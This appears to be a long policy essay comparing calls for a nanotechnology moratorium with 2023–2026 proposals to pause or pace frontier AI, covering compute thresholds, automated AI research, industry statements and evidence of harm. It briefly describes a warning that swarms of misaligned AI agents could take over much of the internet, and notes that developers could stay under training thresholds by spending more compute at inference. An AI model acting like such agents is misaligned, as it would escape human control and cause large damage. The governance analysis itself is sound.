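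The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a law on AI safety disclosure, uses 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. Neither threshold stops a training run. A model's size alone doesn't determine whether it crosses a threshold, since Meta could have made its smaller model exceed the European one by training it on about 24 trillion tokens.

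*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compute threshold that would trigger an actual halt. It rejects tests of dangerous capabilities as the trigger because they can miss kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. Compute is an indirect measure of danger, as the paper acknowledges, but outsiders can count it, and a limit on it takes effect before a dangerous model exists.

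They also distinguish the total number of operations in a run (FLOP) from a computer's speed in operations per second (FLOPS). Regulatory proposals have used both. Regulators can use a limit on speed to identify computers worth watching and a limit on total operations to identify individual runs. A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations per second, one of the figures they mention, would reach the European threshold in about 28 hours at full speed and the Californian one in under 12 days.

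A count of operations is much closer to a usable legal definition than "more powerful than GPT-4", but it has the same basic limitation as the 50% rule for particles. In both cases, regulators chose a quantity because they could measure it, and then set the threshold by judgement.

### How thresholds decay

The particle definition at least stays fixed, whereas a compute threshold covers fewer models of a given capability over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. If a model took 10²⁶ operations to train, a developer could match it with 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three, which is below the European threshold as well.

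Threefold a year is close to a widely cited estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold fall each year. The uncertainty range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, so the compute needed could fall by anywhere from threefold to 28-fold over two years. These figures are based on how well models predicted text, and the compute needed for a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computers, may fall at a different rate.

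The pace may have increased since 2023. According to The Straits Times, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That figure covers overall improvement at one company, so it can't simply replace the older estimate. But if efficiency also improved twice as fast, a threefold yearly fall would become a ninefold one.

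Whether regulators should raise or lower the threshold depends on what they want it to catch. If they want to stop anyone from building a model above a certain level of danger, they have to keep lowering it, and the rule will cover more and more developers. If they only want to watch the few most advanced companies, they may have to raise it. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind top models grew 1.5-billion-fold in fourteen years, or about 4.5-fold a year, so a fixed threshold will eventually be far below the frontier. A law with both aims would need two thresholds.

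For a pause, Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the compute limit, lowering it whenever a model reached a known level on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models had needed. The limit would also include a large safety margin because such tests are imprecise. The AI Act already lets the European Commission change its threshold without new legislation from the full Parliament. Regular revision would work if the tests kept up with the models, but it would make the definition depend partly on the capability testing that counting operations was supposed to avoid.

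Another problem is that the formula above covers only pretraining. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, presented its Grok 4 model in July 2025, it reported using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A rule that counted only pretraining would have missed about half of that compute. SB 53 avoids this by also counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

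Counts of training operations leave out the compute used to run a model after training, which can also make it more capable. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 1,000 tokens, and about a hundred times as many if it first reasons through 100,000. The extra reasoning may let the model solve a problem it otherwise couldn't, with no change in its training total. Someone could therefore stay under a training threshold and make up some of the lost capability by running the model for longer or running many copies together.

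### Automated AI research as a target

The 2026 proposals target the use of AI to do AI research more than the size of training runs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that "we are not there yet". Parekh describes three stages. In the first, people design the experiments and write the code with some help from AI. In the second, which Parekh thinks the industry has reached, AI does most of this work under human supervision. In the third, AI designs, trains and tests its successor with no person involved.

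Under the strict definition, a ban on recursive self-improvement would stop nothing today, just as a ban on molecular manufacturing would have stopped nothing in 2003. Amodei wants "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". These limits would have to take effect during the second stage, while people are still supervising. They therefore require a definition of ordinary AI-assisted research, which is harder to write than a definition of the end point.

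The speed limit is far narrower than the 2023 request in one respect, because it would restrict only one use of new models at a handful of companies. Anthropic's 14-day version also exempts safety and security work, and the company says it used the recent delay in its next model to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its systems.

The wording is vaguer, however. The proposed wait applies to a "significantly more capable" model, which leaves open the same question as "more powerful than GPT-4". A company could release a series of small improvements, none of them significant alone, and never have to wait. Amodei has credited OpenAI with a new way to measure capability based on perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts text. This could allow "significantly more capable" to be defined numerically, but skill at predicting text doesn't fully capture what a model learns from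 reinforcement learning.

The exemption for safety work is also hard to police. Anthropic's rule covers research aimed at making future models more capable, so it depends on the researcher's purpose. If an engineer uses a new model to find out why an older one ignores instructions, the result could make the next model both safer and more useful. An auditor can read the code and the conversations with the model, but can't tell from either which aim the engineer had.

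Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, try to define the target in ways that avoid such questions. They use "pacing" to mean controlling when AI systems above a specified level of capability are developed in a given place. One of their methods specifies how companies must use their compute. A company might have to use at least 70% of it to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else, including training more capable models. Raising the customers' share to 100% would result in a pause.

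Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%, so a company that did capability research there would be giving it to its competitors. Auditors would therefore not have to decide whether a project was really safety research, which makes the scheme easier to audit than a rule about purpose. Lifland and colleagues propose measuring the effect with a combined index of capability tests, some of them private so that companies could not train for them, and adjusting the percentages in response. However, publishing so much could spread useful methods to developers outside the country.

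Another of their methods limits companies to older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. That is three times the longest wait Amodei recommended. Because an age limit applies to every model, nobody has to judge whether a new one is significantly better than the last, but someone must still decide when training ended, which is not obvious if a company keeps adjusting a model after deploying it. Lifland and colleagues also recognise that auditors may have to classify which interactions with a model count as automating AI research.

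One paper describes a limit on risk itself, enforced by independent assessors, as the best system in principle. For example, a company could be required to create less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company that stayed at this limit would create a risk of about 11% over a year. The rule would directly address what people fear, and it would let a company advance faster when it could show that doing so was safe. But nobody can measure such a probability the way a laboratory measures a particle, and the paper acknowledges that subjective assessments leave more room for government incompetence or malice.

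Proposals for an international pause are less developed. Scientific American reported that Anthropic had suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, with few specifics, and had pointed to treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. A treaty can define those missiles by their range, but there is no comparable measure yet for automated AI research. The age of a model and the share of compute devoted to research are reasonable places to start.

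### Lists and case-by-case review

Some specialists thought it was a mistake to seek a general definition of nanomaterials. Andrew Maynard, who studies the risks of new technologies, argued in *Nature* in 2011 that a single definition would miss what matters for risk. According to Bergeson (2011), in *JRC-IHCP Argues for Definition of Engineered Nanomaterials*, Maynard wanted regulators to use nine or ten attributes, including size and surface area, with values that would trigger action. NANOTEC's *Don’t Define Nanomaterials*, a summary of the same article, adds that expert panels could set preliminary values for many materials immediately and change them as evidence grew. Hermann Stamm of the Joint Research Centre replied that regulators urgently needed a definition.

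The Commission adopted a definition less than two months later, as Stamm's side had wanted, but in practice European regulators combined the two approaches. In answers published by EUbusiness, the Commission said each sector would add its own qualifiers, case by case, to identify the materials that needed special attention. The cosmetics law, for instance, covers only nanomaterials that are deliberately manufactured and don't dissolve or break down in the body. Food regulators ask companies for information about small fractions of nanoparticles even in materials that don't meet the legal definition. The US Food and Drug Administration went further towards case-by-case judgement. Under its 2014 guidance, it asks whether a product has been engineered to have properties that come from its small dimensions, even if these are as large as 1,000 nanometres.

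The European Commission had less success with an adjustable threshold. No EU law used the option to set it below 50%, partly because doing so would have required a process for choosing each new figure. When the Commission abolished the option, it pointed out that regulators could still act on materials outside the definition, so they could keep the definition simple and decide separately what to restrict.

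AI regulators can also review case by case. The AI Act allows the European Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it took fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train. Under Amodei's preferred form of pacing, a regulator would block individual models with inadequate safeguards. Case-by-case review is probably more practical for frontier AI than it was for nanomaterials, because a few companies train a small number of frontier models each year, whereas thousands of firms make powders. A regulator could examine every frontier model without first agreeing on a general definition of a powerful model.

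A regulator that rules on unclear cases would need legal authority, and in 2023 Brookings found no American agency with a clear power to halt the training of large models. The regulator would also need a rule for what companies may do before it decides. Letting them proceed until it objects would allow unclear cases by default, while making them wait for approval would in effect impose a moratorium with exceptions.

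## Does it matter who asks?

The best-known calls to halt nanotechnology came from outside the field. Bill Joy was known for writing operating-system software, and the ETC Group and Friends of the Earth were campaign groups. Scientists could reply that these critics did not understand the subject, and hardly anyone in the field was telling ministers otherwise. The people calling for restraint in AI were closer to the work in 2023, and by 2026 they included some who ran AI laboratories.

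### Campaigners and nanoscientists

The ETC Group had some reason to think that outsiders could win. Under an earlier name, the Rural Advancement Foundation International, it had campaigned against crops engineered to produce sterile seed, which it called "Terminator" technology. Monsanto promised in 1999 not to commercialise them, and in 2000 the members of the UN's biodiversity convention recommended against approving field tests until there was enough evidence about their effects. But sterile seed threatened the livelihoods of farmers who replant part of each harvest, and those farmers had organisations and votes, whereas smaller zinc oxide particles in sunscreen threatened nobody's livelihood.

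Some nanoscientists thought the new campaign might repeat the fight over genetically modified crops. In April 2003 Vicki Colvin, a chemist who directed a nanotechnology centre at Rice University in Texas, warned a committee of the US Congress that public opinion could go from "wow" to "yuck", as it had with genetically modified food. Like the ETC Group, she wanted more research into the effects of nanomaterials, but she did not want a moratorium.

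Richard Smalley, also at Rice, had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, the hollow carbon molecules that helped start the field. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that assemblers, the more frightening idea, could not work. A machine that builds atom by atom would need enough fingers to control every atom near the reaction at once, but the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would not all fit. The fingers would also be too sticky, because an atom would bond to the finger carrying it and not come off. Eric Drexler replied that his designs did not use such fingers. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley told him, "You and people around you have scared our children."

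If Smalley was right, Joy had no reason to fear grey goo, but Smalley's argument had no bearing on the particles already in sunscreen, which were the ETC Group's main concern. Smalley also had a stake in the research continuing. He had urged Congress to fund nanotechnology, and in 2000 he co-founded a company to make carbon nanotubes, one of the materials the campaigners were worried about. This doesn't make his chemistry wrong, but a minister who consulted the leading experts was often hearing from people who stood to lose from a halt.

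Voters gave ministers little reason to overrule the experts, because most had barely heard of nanotechnology. In a survey of about 1,000 people for Britain's two academies in early 2004, 29% said they had heard of it and 19% could roughly define it. Of those who could, 68% expected it to improve life and only 4% expected it to make life worse. In an American survey the same year, Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie found that more than 80% had heard little or nothing about it. Awareness stayed low after several years of campaigning. In Hart Research polls for the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research programme in Washington, 42% of American adults had heard nothing about it in 2006, and 49% in 2008.

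### The divided experts of 2023

The leading signatories of the 2023 letter clearly understood AI. Yoshua Bengio had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI, and Stuart Russell had co-written the standard textbook. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. The chief executives who did sign ran smaller companies that were not training rivals to GPT-4, so a pause would have done their businesses little harm.

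Elon Musk registered his own AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter. Critics soon pointed out that a pause at OpenAI would have given a newcomer time to catch up. Musk had worried about AI for many years before he started the company, so the timing doesn't show that he signed for commercial reasons, but it made the letter easier to dismiss.

Bengio's two fellow laureates did not sign the letter. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said he disagreed with its premise. In a public discussion that April with Andrew Ng, the founder of Google's deep-learning team, he argued that governments should regulate products but not research. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May to speak freely about the dangers of AI, but said he had not signed because researchers in China would carry on if Americans stopped.

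Others refused to sign for nearly opposite reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *Time* that the letter asked for too little and that governments should shut down large training runs indefinitely. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, known for an early critique of large language models, objected that the letter focused on hypothetical future dangers rather than present ones.

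A government that asked leading experts about a nanotechnology moratorium in 2003 would have heard fairly consistent advice against it. If it had asked about an AI pause in 2023, it would have heard several incompatible answers from people of equal standing. That disagreement would have given it less reason to reject a pause outright, but no clear reason to impose one.

### The employees' statement

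In July 2026 the request came from employees of frontier AI companies, 1,386 of whom have signed a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI could make the future dramatically better but that this was not guaranteed. They said the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. They thought it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, but saw a real risk that capabilities would improve faster than people could learn to understand or control the systems.

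Industry, governments and society might therefore need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. The signatories did not think anyone had this option yet. Every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing the whole frontier do not exist. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, building on existing work to monitor the release of frontier models.

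The signatories include three chief scientists, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Shengjia Zhao of Meta's AI division and John Schulman of Thinking Machines, along with Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind, Shane Legg. Two chief executives also signed, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Nanotechnology had no comparable statement. One would have required Smalley and the research directors of the main nanotube companies to ask Congress for a way to slow their own industry.

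The employees asked for much less than the signatories of 2023, though. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, or say what should trigger a slowdown or who should decide on one. Someone who believed that companies should go at full speed for now could still sign, which probably helped attract so many names.

The comments some of them added show how much they differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that to survive, people must coordinate to slow the race. Sutskever supported the proposal but warned that it would work only internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". Schulman hoped laboratories would voluntarily start designing the mechanisms before the government became involved.

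### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces posts in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The first post had 172 million views when Mok copied it. Coxon also said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives sounded calmer in the press than in private.

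Quitting a job at a leading laboratory is better evidence of sincerity than signing a statement and staying. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed, publicly confirmed part of what Coxon had said. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

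These statements are strong evidence against the theory that talk of extinction is only marketing, since few companies would advertise that they lack a plan. They are weaker evidence about the size of the risk. Mok points out that even the best-placed experts rely on subjective estimates, in which both the percentage and the period are somewhat arbitrary. Hubinger knows much more than an outsider about how Anthropic's models behave, but there is no data on past superintelligences from which anyone could calculate the 10% figure.

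### How rival executives answered

Amodei published his proposal to pace the frontier on a Saturday morning, four days after Coxon resigned. Musk posted "Dario is right" about an hour later. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at half past twelve that "we need to pace the frontier". By the evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called the essay's direction correct but said the details needed work. He also mentioned his company's own proposal for an industry-wide standards body. Musk had signed the 2023 letter, although Axios, which Mok quotes, described him as having stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown.

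Agreeing in a post requires no sacrifice, but Altman also announced a decision that might. He told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Outsiders can't tell how much of that decision was about safety, since companies also delay share sales for ordinary financial reasons.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia was the most prominent dissenter. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that he told CBS there was "a 0% chance" that the world would end in 2030. He called the warnings irresponsible and unscientific, and suspected the people making them of hidden motives. He accepted that safety concerns were legitimate, but saw them mainly as an engineering problem on which companies should spend more. He also thought existing law should hold companies to account before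 anyone wrote new rules for AI.

Huang's 0% applies to a narrower claim than Amodei's. Amodei had warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That could happen without the world ending in 2030 or at any other time.

Only weeks earlier, Huang had sounded more sympathetic, saying that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). The two remarks are compatible if he thinks worried companies should slow down on their own and leave the others alone. He later pressed Amodei about the warnings in person at the White House (Stan, 2026, *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House*).

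Nvidia sells the chips on which most frontier companies train their models, and Hong notes that the AI boom has made it the most valuable company in the world. A slower race would probably reduce its orders. Like Smalley in 2001, Huang is an expert whose reassurance also suits his business. He accuses the laboratory heads of ulterior motives, but his own financial interest is at least as obvious.

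### Is the request self-serving?

A company may ask for rules on its own industry because they will hurt its competitors more. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, made this case against Amodei within a week. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine. But Anthropic was winning the AI race, had just finished two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. Karpf concluded that Amodei's fears came second to his commercial ambitions, because he was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

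Karpf thought every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic. If everyone slows down together, the leading company keeps its lead. If governments require the tests that Anthropic already runs, only its competitors have to pay for new procedures. Amodei has openly presented the first effect as an advantage of the plan, writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

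Karpf complains more specifically about the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to bank supervisors. Karpf answers that bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines, whereas Anthropic was inviting its evaluators and could ask them to leave.

Pay is a problem too. Karpf had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills who works in the same office for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and may be reluctant to offend a future employer. Paying evaluators comparable salaries would probably require money from investors in AI. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned large fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it and failed to expose its fraud.

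This is a good objection to voluntary evaluators but not to compulsory ones. Amodei had already called on governments to require evaluators at other frontier companies, and the law he proposed in November would also let the government block a dangerous model, including one of Anthropic's. That is hard to describe as industry self-regulation. Karpf's questions about pay and independence remain, because a law could require evaluators without saying who employs them.

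Self-interest also doesn't settle whether a proposal is good, since the same rule could protect the public and help Anthropic. The charge of self-interest is still a reason to check the details, especially whether a rule would bind Anthropic when it became inconvenient. The company's decision to postpone pretraining its next model is some evidence in its favour because the delay gave competitors time to catch up, although the delay was short and Anthropic chose its length.

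### Why not simply slow down?

David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was the White House's AI "czar" until March, was blunter. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told the two companies to go ahead and slow down. He said they were the frontier, so they could avoid building superintelligence by agreeing not to build it. He objected to what he thought they wanted in return: a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and a government approval process that would replace product liability, under which people can sue over harm from a defective product.

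The insiders answer that a company that slows down alone loses customers, staff and investment to its competitors, which keep advancing the frontier. The companies need to slow down together, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to delay their next models by six months, a court might treat the agreement as a conspiracy to withhold a better product. This is why Amodei wanted government help with coordination.

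This problem partly applies to Sacks's advice. Companies that agree not to build something might break antitrust law, even though any one of them could lawfully make that decision alone. Sacks advises the president on science and cannot promise that prosecutors or private plaintiffs won't bring a case. However, companies could ask the Department of Justice in advance whether it intends to challenge a specific agreement, and they wouldn't need a general exemption to do so. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose another way to structure the safety talks.

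Sacks is right that the companies could do more on their own than they have. For instance, Anthropic waits far less time before using a new model for AI research than Amodei recommends for the whole industry.

Sacks and Huang also suspected that the companies wanted to escape existing law. Huang said they were "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have". Amodei's November proposal doesn't fit this description, because it would preserve negligence claims. Liability is a limited means of control, though, because it usually works after the damage, and a company can't pay out more than it and its insurers have. That may be enough for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it is much less likely to be enough for the disasters that Amodei and Hubinger describe.

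### What the public thinks

More Americans now have opinions about AI than ever did about nanotechnology. The polling centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States and only 8% said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans. The margin of error for the whole sample was 2.9 percentage points, which is too small for sampling error to explain the majority.

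*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, President Trump's main reason for refusing to slow down. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

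A person who thinks AI is moving too fast doesn't necessarily want a moratorium. Some respondents may have been thinking mainly of their jobs, since about as many wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. They also had no obvious party to vote for. Labow reports that 39% trusted neither party on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans.

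Public support has also failed to produce a pause before. In April 2023, YouGov found that 69% of American adults supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, but the government did not impose one. The subject was new to most people then, and their support in a poll put no politician's seat at risk. Ortutay and Sanders write that by autumn 2026, the data centres that power AI had become a prominent issue in major election campaigns.

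### What insider support has produced

Insiders got a hearing sooner than outsiders had. Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, six technology executives went to the White House and signed its voluntary accord. The essay may not have prompted this, because a series of AI safety failures had already put pressure on Washington. Basu sums up that day's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", which is close to the opposite of what the insiders had asked for.

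The July statement has had at most a small result. The employees wanted an international effort to build tools for pacing. The closest thing so far, which Amodei welcomed, is a hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other. A hotline could help contain an accident, but it doesn't let either country check how fast the other is training models.

The insiders' main advantage is that they can carry out some of their own proposals. The ETC Group could not have removed nanoparticles from sunscreens itself, whereas Anthropic has postponed a training run and embedded evaluators have started work at the company.

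Insiders can also block regulation. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and had advised several AI companies, said in November that he used to favour narrow technical rules but that the companies had blocked them for years. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hendrycks now wants an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. It would exempt specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and let companies keep selling their existing models. If Hendrycks is right that the companies blocked narrower rules, they helped create the demand for a pause that Amodei calls infeasible. Hendrycks also thinks that the midterm elections showed how strongly voters feel about AI, and that politicians in Washington can now discuss a pause openly.

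## Does evidence of harm decide the outcome?

In 2003, campaigners for a nanotechnology moratorium had almost no measured injuries to cite, and the danger most people had heard of was imaginary. Researchers produced better evidence between 2004 and 2008, and governments responded with small precautions but no moratorium. The argument for an AI pause in 2023 was largely about future systems, but by 2026 investigators had real incidents to study.

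### Grey goo

Eric Drexler described the grey goo disaster in *Engines of Creation* in 1986. A machine that places atoms one at a time makes almost nothing in a day, so a useful factory would need an enormous number of them. Drexler's early designs therefore relied on machines that copied themselves. If every machine built one copy of itself an hour, a single machine would become about a trillion after 40 hours. That growth would make the method productive, but also make an escape very dangerous.

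In their 2004 paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that manufacturers could expand capacity exponentially without self-copying machines. They described a desktop factory with tiny tools fixed in place. Small tools make components, and larger tools join them. The factory can make the parts of another factory, so capacity can still double, but no single tool can reproduce, move around or consume natural materials.

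Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, concluded that nobody had an incentive to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would require. He called the scenario "an obsolete distraction" and said that researchers had begun dropping small self-replicating designs more than a decade earlier, well before Bill Joy's essay. He accepted that such a machine is physically possible, and he and Phoenix thought governments should prohibit it. They were more worried about other weapons that would be easier to build with advanced nanotechnology.

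The grey goo scenario hurt the campaigners because their opponents could refute it without discussing the nanoparticles in sunscreen. The ETC Group had set the scenario aside in 2002, but the press kept bringing it up. When Prince Charles raised concerns about nanotechnology in 2003, newspapers ran headlines saying he feared grey goo. The next year he wrote in the *Independent on Sunday* that he had never used the phrase and did not believe tiny robots would devour the planet. By then many readers associated any worry about nanotechnology with science fiction.

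The scenario also distorted the scientific argument. Drexler complained that researchers who wanted to protect their own work from association with grey goo had responded with "false scientific denials" of molecular manufacturing itself. He was defending his own idea, and nobody has yet shown that it works. A scientist could reject grey goo and still think inhaled nanoparticles needed testing, but the public debate obscured that position.

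### Carbon-60 in fish

The first widely reported measurement of harm came in the spring of 2004. Eva Oberdörster, a toxicologist at Southern Methodist University, kept nine young largemouth bass for 48 hours in water containing 0.5 parts per million of carbon-60, a molecule of 60 carbon atoms arranged in a hollow ball. She kept nine others in clean water for the same time. The exposed fish had 17 times as much oxidative damage to the fats in their brains, including those in cell membranes, as the unexposed fish.

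None of the exposed fish died or behaved differently, according to Science News' *Tiny Trouble*. Oberdörster also tested water fleas and calculated that 0.8 parts per million would kill half of them in 48 hours, which she described as moderately toxic. Semiconductor Digest's *Environmental journal publishes controversial buckyball study* (2004) reported that the fish results had caused considerable debate inside and outside the industry before a journal published them.

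The experiment was small. The fish lived three to a tank and shared its water, so Oberdörster was in effect comparing three tanks with three others. Four fish at twice the concentration showed no clearly larger effect, possibly because they were smaller. Exposed fish tended to have slightly less damage in the liver and gills than unexposed fish.

Much of the original damage may also have come from the way chemists at Rice University had prepared the carbon-60. It barely dissolves in water, so they first dissolved it in a solvent called tetrahydrofuran and then tried to remove the solvent. In 2006 Oberdörster and two colleagues compared this preparation with carbon-60 that they had stirred into water for a long time. The solvent-prepared version killed every fathead minnow within 18 hours, while the stirred version had no visible effect on the fish in 48 hours. The next year, Theodore Henry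 and colleagues traced the harm in young zebrafish to breakdown products of the solvent.

No government restricted carbon-60 because of the fish experiment. When Britain's academies reported less than four months later, they found virtually no information about the effects of nanoparticles on species other than humans. Their advice to keep such particles out of the environment depended more on this lack of information than on one experiment, so it remained sensible after the fish result became doubtful.

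### Magic Nano

The first apparent human victims of nanotechnology were reported in March 2006. German discount shops had sold an aerosol called Magic Nano, which coated glass and bathroom tiles to repel water and dirt. People who sprayed it in poorly ventilated rooms began coughing and struggling for breath. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) received reports of 97 incidents between 27 and 30 March. *Cases of Poisoning Reported by Physicians* (Hahn, Begemann and colleagues, 2007) later put the total at 150, including 8 people with fluid in their lungs.

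The distributor began a recall within a day, before anyone knew what was making people ill. On 6 April, ETC Group's *Nanotech Product Recall Underscores Need for Nanotech Moratorium* (2006) renewed the group's demand for a halt to laboratory research and called for a recall of consumer products containing engineered nanoparticles. The group's director, Pat Mooney, conceded that "we don't really know if nanotechnology is to blame". He argued that the regulatory gap the group had complained of in 2002 was still open, which was true regardless of what the product contained.

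On 26 May the BfR announced that the sprays contained no nanoparticles. According to BfR's *Nano particles were not the cause of health problems* (2006), the manufacturers' information and tests by two specialist laboratories both supported this, and the "nano" in the name referred to the very thin film the product left on a surface. The same liquid had been sold in pump bottles for years without any reports of illness.

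Hahn and colleagues attributed the difference to droplet size. A pump produces droplets more than 100 micrometres across, which are too large to reach the air sacs of the lungs, whereas the aerosol produced a much finer mist. The active ingredients had also largely disappeared during manufacture, so customers were inhaling a mixture of solvents. Doctors in several countries had seen similar outbreaks, each affecting 100 to 200 people, from sprays for waterproofing leather.

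The correction spread slowly. Nearly three weeks after the BfR's announcement, Awasthi (2006) still wrote in *Nanoparticle safety under scanner* that the product contained silicate nanoparticles. But for anyone who had heard the correction, the recall no longer supported a moratorium. Campaigners who link a demand to a new accident may lose the argument when investigators find a different cause, even if they had sensible reasons for the demand before the accident.

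The authorities stopped sales faster than in any other episode connected with nanotechnology, although the product contained no nanotechnology. They could act without knowing the cause because the injured people had all used the same two sprays, which shops could easily remove. A moratorium on nanomaterials would have needed evidence about a whole class of substances.

The investigation did expose a regulatory gap. The distributor did not know what was in its own product, and its suppliers claimed trade secrets. Hahn and colleagues wanted companies to deposit the full recipes of such products where doctors could get them in an emergency. They also wanted labels on sprays containing nanoparticles and a register of products that used them.

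### Long nanotubes in mice

The strongest evidence came in May 2008, when Craig Poland, Ken Donaldson and colleagues published a pilot study of carbon nanotubes. Asbestos is dangerous because its fibres are long and thin and the body cannot break them down, and some nanotubes have the same shape. The researchers injected 50 micrograms of material into the abdomens of mice. The abdominal cavity has the same kind of lining as the space around the lungs, where asbestos causes a cancer called mesothelioma. Some mice received long nanotubes, others short or tangled ones, and others long or short asbestos fibres.

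The long nanotubes caused inflammation within a day and clusters of immune cells within a week, much as long asbestos did. The short and tangled nanotubes caused little of either. Immune cells called macrophages normally swallow foreign particles, but they cannot enclose a fibre longer than about 15 to 20 micrometres, and the failed attempt prolongs the inflammation. The study was better designed than the fish study because the researchers compared nanotubes of different lengths with asbestos, whose dangers were well known.

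A week was too short for tumours to appear. Earlier that year, Atsuya Takagi and colleagues in Japan had reported mesothelioma in mice after injecting nanotubes, but they used a dose 60 times as large and mice bred to be prone to cancer. In both studies the researchers also bypassed the lungs. According to Chemistry World's *Mouse study confirms long straight nanofibres could pose a health risk*, nobody yet knew whether workers could inhale enough to be harmed, and Donaldson asked for more research on workplace exposure.

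Later work further narrowed the range of nanotubes thought to be dangerous. Osmond-McLeod reports in *Durability and inflammogenic impact of carbon nanotubes compared with asbestos fibres* that one type of long nanotube lost many of its long fibres after ten weeks in a solution resembling lung fluid, after which it no longer caused the same inflammation in mice. A rule covering all carbon nanotubes would therefore treat dangerous and fairly harmless kinds alike.

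By 2008 manufacturers were producing thousands of tonnes of carbon nanotubes a year. In 2009 Britain's Health and Safety Executive advised employers to strictly control exposure to them, and other workplace rules followed. These measures responded directly to the kind of harm the researchers had found, but they left companies free to make and sell nanotubes.

### The harms of 2023

Andrew Maynard (one of Poland's co-authors) and a colleague compared nanotechnology and AI in The Conversation. They described grey goo as nanotechnology's own existential risk and argued that both fields also had more tangible problems that needed attention. Critics of the 2023 pause letter made much the same distinction.

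Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on the risks of language models that produce fluent text without understanding it. The signatories of the pause letter cited the paper to support a claim about AI with "human-competitive intelligence". Bender objected that the paper was about existing language models, not hypothetical systems.

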